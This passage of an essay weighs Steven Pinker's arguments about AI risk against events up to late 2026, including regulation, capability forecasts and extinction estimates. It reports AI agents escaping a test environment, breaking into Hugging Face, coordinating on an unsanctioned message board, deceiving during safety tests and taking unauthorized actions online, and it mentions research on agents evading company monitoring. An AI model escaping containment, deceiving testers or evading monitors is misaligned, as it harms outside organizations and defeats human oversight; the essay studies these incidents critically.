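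Russell replied in 2020, in the conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, that testing can't be relied on so heavily. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications, he said, and still missed an error in the circuitry. A powerful AI would be far harder to test, because the tests would have to cover how it and the world affect each other. The tester would have to simulate the whole world and every way the system might use it.

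Pinker turned this around, arguing that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee what a machine will do, it is also too complicated for the machine to outwit everyone in it. This is a real problem for scenarios in which an AI's plans never fail, but it does less to rule out serious harm from a machine whose plans fail often.

Russell also disputed what a safety culture is. He said that in nuclear engineering, people point out that a design could fail in some terrible way so that someone changes it. He compared refusing to discuss the failure to the behavior of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl. He also recalled Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, saying that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximizing clicks, LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing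 that years ago because it was the incorrect objective.

### What companies and governments have done

Much of the record since then supports Pinker. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

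Pinker also allowed that careless engineers might need regulation, and some states have since passed AI safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws rely heavily on disclosure, and California's lets companies decide much of what their frameworks contain.

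Outside testing has also found gaps in OpenAI's safeguards. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid the company's monitoring. When the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training where reward hacking develops. It has since begun monitoring those runs for its most capable models. Pinker could cite this as normal engineering, in which a flaw is found and fixed, although the system was already in use when METR began testing it.

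### When the tests went wrong

The strongest evidence against Pinker comes from OpenAI's July 2026 tests of how well its models could attack software. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) explains that the company had relaxed some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the open internet. The isolation failed, and agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to an independent report described in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

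Other testers had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had left a test environment and entered other organizations' systems, and *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (Brangham and Norris) mentions a comparable event at Meta. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported that even the AI Security Institute lost control of an evaluation, during which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online. Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to investigate both companies over such incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the possible fines at up to 3% of yearly sales.

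Skeptics about AI doom think "rogue" is the wrong word for all this. Speaking about the public alarm in October 2026, Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, called the fear that machines will come alive and rise up "complete and absolute nonsense" (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). He takes nearer risks seriously, including cybersecurity and product liability, and distinguishes agents from chatbots, which he says can't do harm themselves. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that in some later incidents OpenAI apparently hadn't restricted its agents from entering outside systems, so the company is responsible. That argument doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had tried to keep the agents isolated.

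Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes this criticism most sharply in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident, and says talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid responsibility.

It is hard to explain the Hugging Face breach in a way that leaves both Pinker's will-to-power argument and his confidence in engineering intact. If Khlaaf is right, the incidents don't support stories of machines that want power, so the will-to-power argument survives. But her explanation also means the engineers were careless, and Pinker had relied on them to be careful. If they were careful and the agents got out anyway, the problem is his faith in testing.

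### Has the culture of engineering changed?

Pinker said he would worry if the culture of engineering changed radically, and his example was an untested system running an electric power plant.

By that example, his condition hasn't been met. The worst incidents happened while companies were testing their models, which is what he said engineers would do. The companies investigated and published accounts of what had gone wrong. They also restrict some models, invite outsiders in and answer to regulators, and their employees constantly argue about safety. None of the incidents came close to threatening human existence. Early aviation had a far deadlier record and became very safe.

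The other side has a serious case. Relaxing a system's safeguards and relying on one barrier is poor practice in any field where failure is dangerous. Disclosure hasn't always been prompt either. Moody (2026), who also rejects the word "rogue", writes that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki in another incident, which the company seems to have known about for months before the public did. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports his resignation and a statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade. Hubinger may be badly wrong, but an aircraft maker whose senior safety staff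 said that about its planes would not keep selling them.

Competition discourages caution. If a company spends another three months on testing and its rivals don't wait, it alone bears the disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit. Gray Swan's list of recent model reports has five from Google DeepMind and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Fast releases aren't necessarily careless, but they leave less time to check whether they are. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate on the pace of frontier AI development, which suggests that he doesn't expect companies to slow down enough on their own.

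Perhaps "change" is the wrong test, because AI companies never had the safety habits of aircraft makers to lose. They grew out of the software industry, where firms have long released products with known faults and fixed them later. Pinker took his evidence from the most safety-conscious branches of engineering and assumed that AI would belong with them. Some AI practices, mostly the newer ones, now meet that standard, and companies adopted several of them under pressure from people who worried about the dangers he dismissed.

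## How have his forecasts and his own position fared since 2018?

How much harm careless engineering can do depends on how capable the systems become. Pinker made three claims about that on the Lex Fridman Podcast that readers can now check:

- Most deep learning systems lacked "a semantic level", an understanding of how things work and what causes what.
- The "sheer size" of a neural network would not give it structure and knowledge, though a "suitably engineered" one might have them.
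- Methods that needed hundreds of thousands of examples would not lead to sudden, exponential self-improvement.

Pinker's remark about understanding was fair for 2018. Philosophers still dispute whether language models understand anything, but his examples were practical abilities, and models have mostly overcome that weakness on practical tests. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached 94% by September 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

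OpenAI tested Pinker's claim about size fairly directly in 2020, when it made GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and trained it on far more text, but changed little else in the design. GPT-3 could answer many more factual questions and do new tasks after being given a few examples, so size and data together supplied more structure and knowledge than Pinker expected. Developers have since added much more than size, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Pinker can fairly call the results "suitably engineered". The claim therefore remains in dispute, though it is hard to imagine a successful system that he couldn't describe that way.

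His forecast about self-improvement has held so far. AI has improved very fast, but no system has become all-powerful overnight. His reason, that there aren't hundreds of thousands of problems like curing cancer to train on, has held up less well. Alexander points out that an internal OpenAI model recently solved Navier-Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow, even though there weren't hundreds of thousands of similar solved problems to train on. Models can evidently apply what they learn from ordinary problems to unusual ones.

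A slower version of the loop may already have started, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says many people who work on AI and its safety believe that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that progress will then speed up dramatically. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatans. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but added, "We also might not." Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation to take until about 2040, still gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is far too high to call the idea "fanciful". He gave that estimate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*,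 which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released in November 2026.

One reason to doubt a sudden jump in AI progress is that faster work at one stage can pile up at the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If AI research has similar bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, AI could speed up its own development without a sudden jump.

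### Did he underrate each new model?

Alexander accuses Pinker of repeatedly making the same mistake. He wrote in October that at each GPT level, Pinker seemed to find it "implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it was already". He says the pattern began in 2019, around GPT-2, and gives further examples from 2022 and 2023.

The 2022 example comes from Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, which includes an essay by Pinker. Gary Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making these mistakes. Pinker asked whether each larger GPT would avoid the previous one's blunders, and answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it." He agreed with Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis that enormous training sets could at best compensate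 for the lack of a model of the world.

GPT-4 could count the trophies, so Alexander is right that the doubt was misplaced. Pinker also wrote in the essay that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. He thought this was because the program had no way to take in or express intentions. His remark about how people used GPT-3 became outdated even sooner, because ChatGPT appeared five months later and people soon used it for all three tasks.

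But Alexander's summary goes further than what Pinker wrote. In the same essay, Pinker predicted "better and better gadgets" and admitted that the new models had refuted his intuitions about what such large networks could do. He doubted that bigger models would stop making their typical mistakes, which is different from thinking that AI had stopped improving.

The 2023 example comes from an interview about ChatGPT in the Harvard Gazette (2023). Alexander recalls Pinker's observation that the AI of the day couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He quotes Pinker's remark "I doubt it will improve exponentially" and responds with a chart of AI's progress since then. Taken literally, the remark is about the pace of improvement and allows for a lot of it, but it was still a poor forecast of the next three years.

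A fairer criticism is that Pinker expected the weaknesses of then-current models to last much longer than they did. Many others made a similar mistake. Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The least accurate were members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction.

Alexander concedes that progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this at any particular level, such as just below human ability. Pinker's best attempt at a reason is his account of what intelligence is.

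### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker defined intelligence in the 2022 debate as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". A smart basketball strategy would be stupid if the team were trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. On this view, "general intelligence" is a meaningless phrase, and so is "superintelligence" if it means having much more of it.

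Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition of superintelligence. His example was an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He thought people would soon have little intellectual work left except understanding and carrying out the machines' ideas. If a computer can in principle simulate a brain, whether anyone can build such an AI is no longer a philosophical question but an engineering one.

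Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker saw nothing superintelligent about a machine that reached that conclusion in seconds. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps. If each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of candidate theories, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

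Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". His imagined machine is a sped-up copy of Einstein, so it already has Einstein's knack for skipping hopeless theories. He is right about that, because a thousand years of Einstein at his best would be nothing like a blind search.

Experiments are a more convincing obstacle to rapid discovery. Pinker pointed out that particle accelerators and clinical trials produce data "at a rate set by the world". If a discovery takes five years of thinking and five years of experiments that can't be sped up, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from ten years to just over five. Mathematics usually requires no experiments, so the same speed-up would apply to almost all of the work. This fits the recent record fairly well, since many of AI's most spectacular results are in mathematics. But the argument is less reassuring about hacking, because a machine attacking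 software can find out immediately whether an idea works.

Alexander answered in October that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass people. He also cited *g*, the statistical factor behind IQ tests, which reflects how people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, and across species of primates and birds. Alexander sees the same pattern across generations of AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

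Pinker accepts that *g* is a meaningful variable in people, but he compares it to horsepower, which is real but doesn't explain how a car moves. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, the writer Richard Hanania recounts suggesting to him that arguments over *g* had primed people to imagine a single scale running across species. The pattern among AI models may also have a mundane cause: newer models usually get more computing power and data, and developers try to improve many skills at once. But horsepower predicts a car's speed fairly well, and a similarly rough predictor may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the next model will be more dangerous.

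Pinker's picture fits the unevenness of particular models better. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence of a leading model but had become less useful in many ways. Pinker is probably right that no machine will ever be omniscient, but an uneven one could still be dangerous if it were superb at breaking into computers.

### Are the odds of extinction real measurements?

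Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarked in his November essay that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker called such numbers "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written in Rand's voice.

Pinker also noted that 2027, the year "AI 2027" had given as most likely, was about six weeks away. This blurs two dates. In the passage he quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030. "AI 2027" gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI to match human ability.

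People in the AI industry call their estimate of the chance of extinction "p(doom)". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support these figures and that they seem authoritative because they sound scientific. Her example is Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. The estimates also change as people repeat them. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade" in September 2026, and Shendruk restates it as "by 2030".

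Pinker and Shendruk are right that nobody has measured the risk. A weather forecaster who predicts a 20% chance of rain on hundreds of days can check whether it rained on about a fifth of them, but nobody can build such a record for human extinction. Surveys don't solve the problem. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Most were academics with no company affiliation, so the result is good evidence that the worry isn't just corporate hype, but much weaker evidence that 10% is the right number.

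The same objection applies to Pinker's own estimate. On the podcast he said that some imaginable threats have "infinitesimal probabilities". That claim is more confident than Alexander's and has no better data behind it. He supports it by arguing that stories of doom depend on too many doubtful steps. In a statement posted on Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained of people who lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

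Long chains do lower the odds. If a disaster requires five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With a 10% chance at each step, it falls to 1 in 100,000. So a five-step chain can leave a risk close to Alexander's range or a negligible one, depending on how likely each step is. A second, independent route with the same 17% chance would raise the total to about 31%.

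### Does talk of doom crowd out other dangers?

Pinker thought that fear of AI made people fatalistic and used up worry they needed for pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. He also thought the "rationality community", which overlaps with the people most worried about AI, got an intellectual thrill from inventing new things to fear.

*Enlightenment Now* supports the claim about fatalism with a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looked grim, so people had to focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. This doesn't show that talk of doom causes despair, because gloomy people may just agree with gloomy statements. Randle and Eckersley's 2015 paper on their survey, *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and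 different societal responses*, reports that about half of all respondents agreed with the statement about a grim future. Almost 80% agreed that people needed to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. The shares total well over 100%, so many people must have agreed with both, and a grim outlook needn't stop people from wanting to act.

Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, attacked Pinker's chapter at length in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Torres found at least two quotations taken "completely" out of context and "a small village of straw men", including Pinker's account of misaligned superintelligence. In the second part of the critique, Torres called Pinker's phrase "drumbeat of doom" misleading.

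Torres also made the case in *Salon*, and the biologist Jerry Coyne published Pinker's reply on Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker said that Torres was trying to build a career on warnings that the book dismissed. This comment about motive seems at odds with Pinker's 2026 plea to Alexander not to confuse attacking an idea with attacking a person. Coyne gave a better defense of the book. He thought the alleged errors were mainly differences of opinion about AI and disputes about whether quotations reflected the real views of the people quoted. But even an accurate quotation can mislead, and a reader who met Stuart Russell in *Enlightenment Now* as a voice for safety in engineering might not guess how seriously he takes the danger.

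Two other replies challenge the logic of the worry budget. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, accepted the concern about resources but said it begged the question, because AI deserves resources if and only if the risk is serious. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* objects that Pinker offers no way to weigh the psychological costs of alarm against a possible catastrophe. A limited budget is a reason to set priorities, but it doesn't determine how high a priority AI should be.

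Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the crowding-out claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about AI's immediate harms, which worried them more. Reading a few headlines is much weaker exposure than years of news coverage, and the experiments compared AI's dangers only with one another, not with nuclear war or climate change. Even so, the result counts against Pinker. His argument is more plausible for money and talent, since a researcher who makes a career of alignment isn't available to work on vaccines.

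AI now also affects some of the dangers Pinker ranked above it, especially cyberattacks. By mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, although attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Mowshowitz reports that by early December American security agencies had issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were urging a rapid switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

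The AI in "AI 2027" kills people with biological weapons, so better defenses against disease would also help with both pandemics, which are on Pinker's list of dangers, and the threat from AI, which he dismisses.

### What Pinker holds now

Pinker accepts that AI is dangerous in ordinary ways. In 2022 he listed mass unemployment caused by systems that replace workers, unfair treatment by systems that sort people using their data, and abuse of systems built to fool people. He expected as many other hazards as there are AI systems. Each would need its own mix of "policies and patches", as falls, fires and drownings do. His September 2026 letter is subtitled "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive."

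In that letter, Pinker still called most doom scenarios preposterous. He first repeated the argument he had made to Aaronson, this time against doomers who extrapolate intelligence from animals through dull and smart people to a machine with "perfect omniscience".

Robbins's satire lists liability and payment for harm among the safeguards in his November essay. By its account, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it, though Alexander also wants limits on computing power. Pinker sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves. They would have a commercial reason to do so, since waiting for human approval slows a system down.
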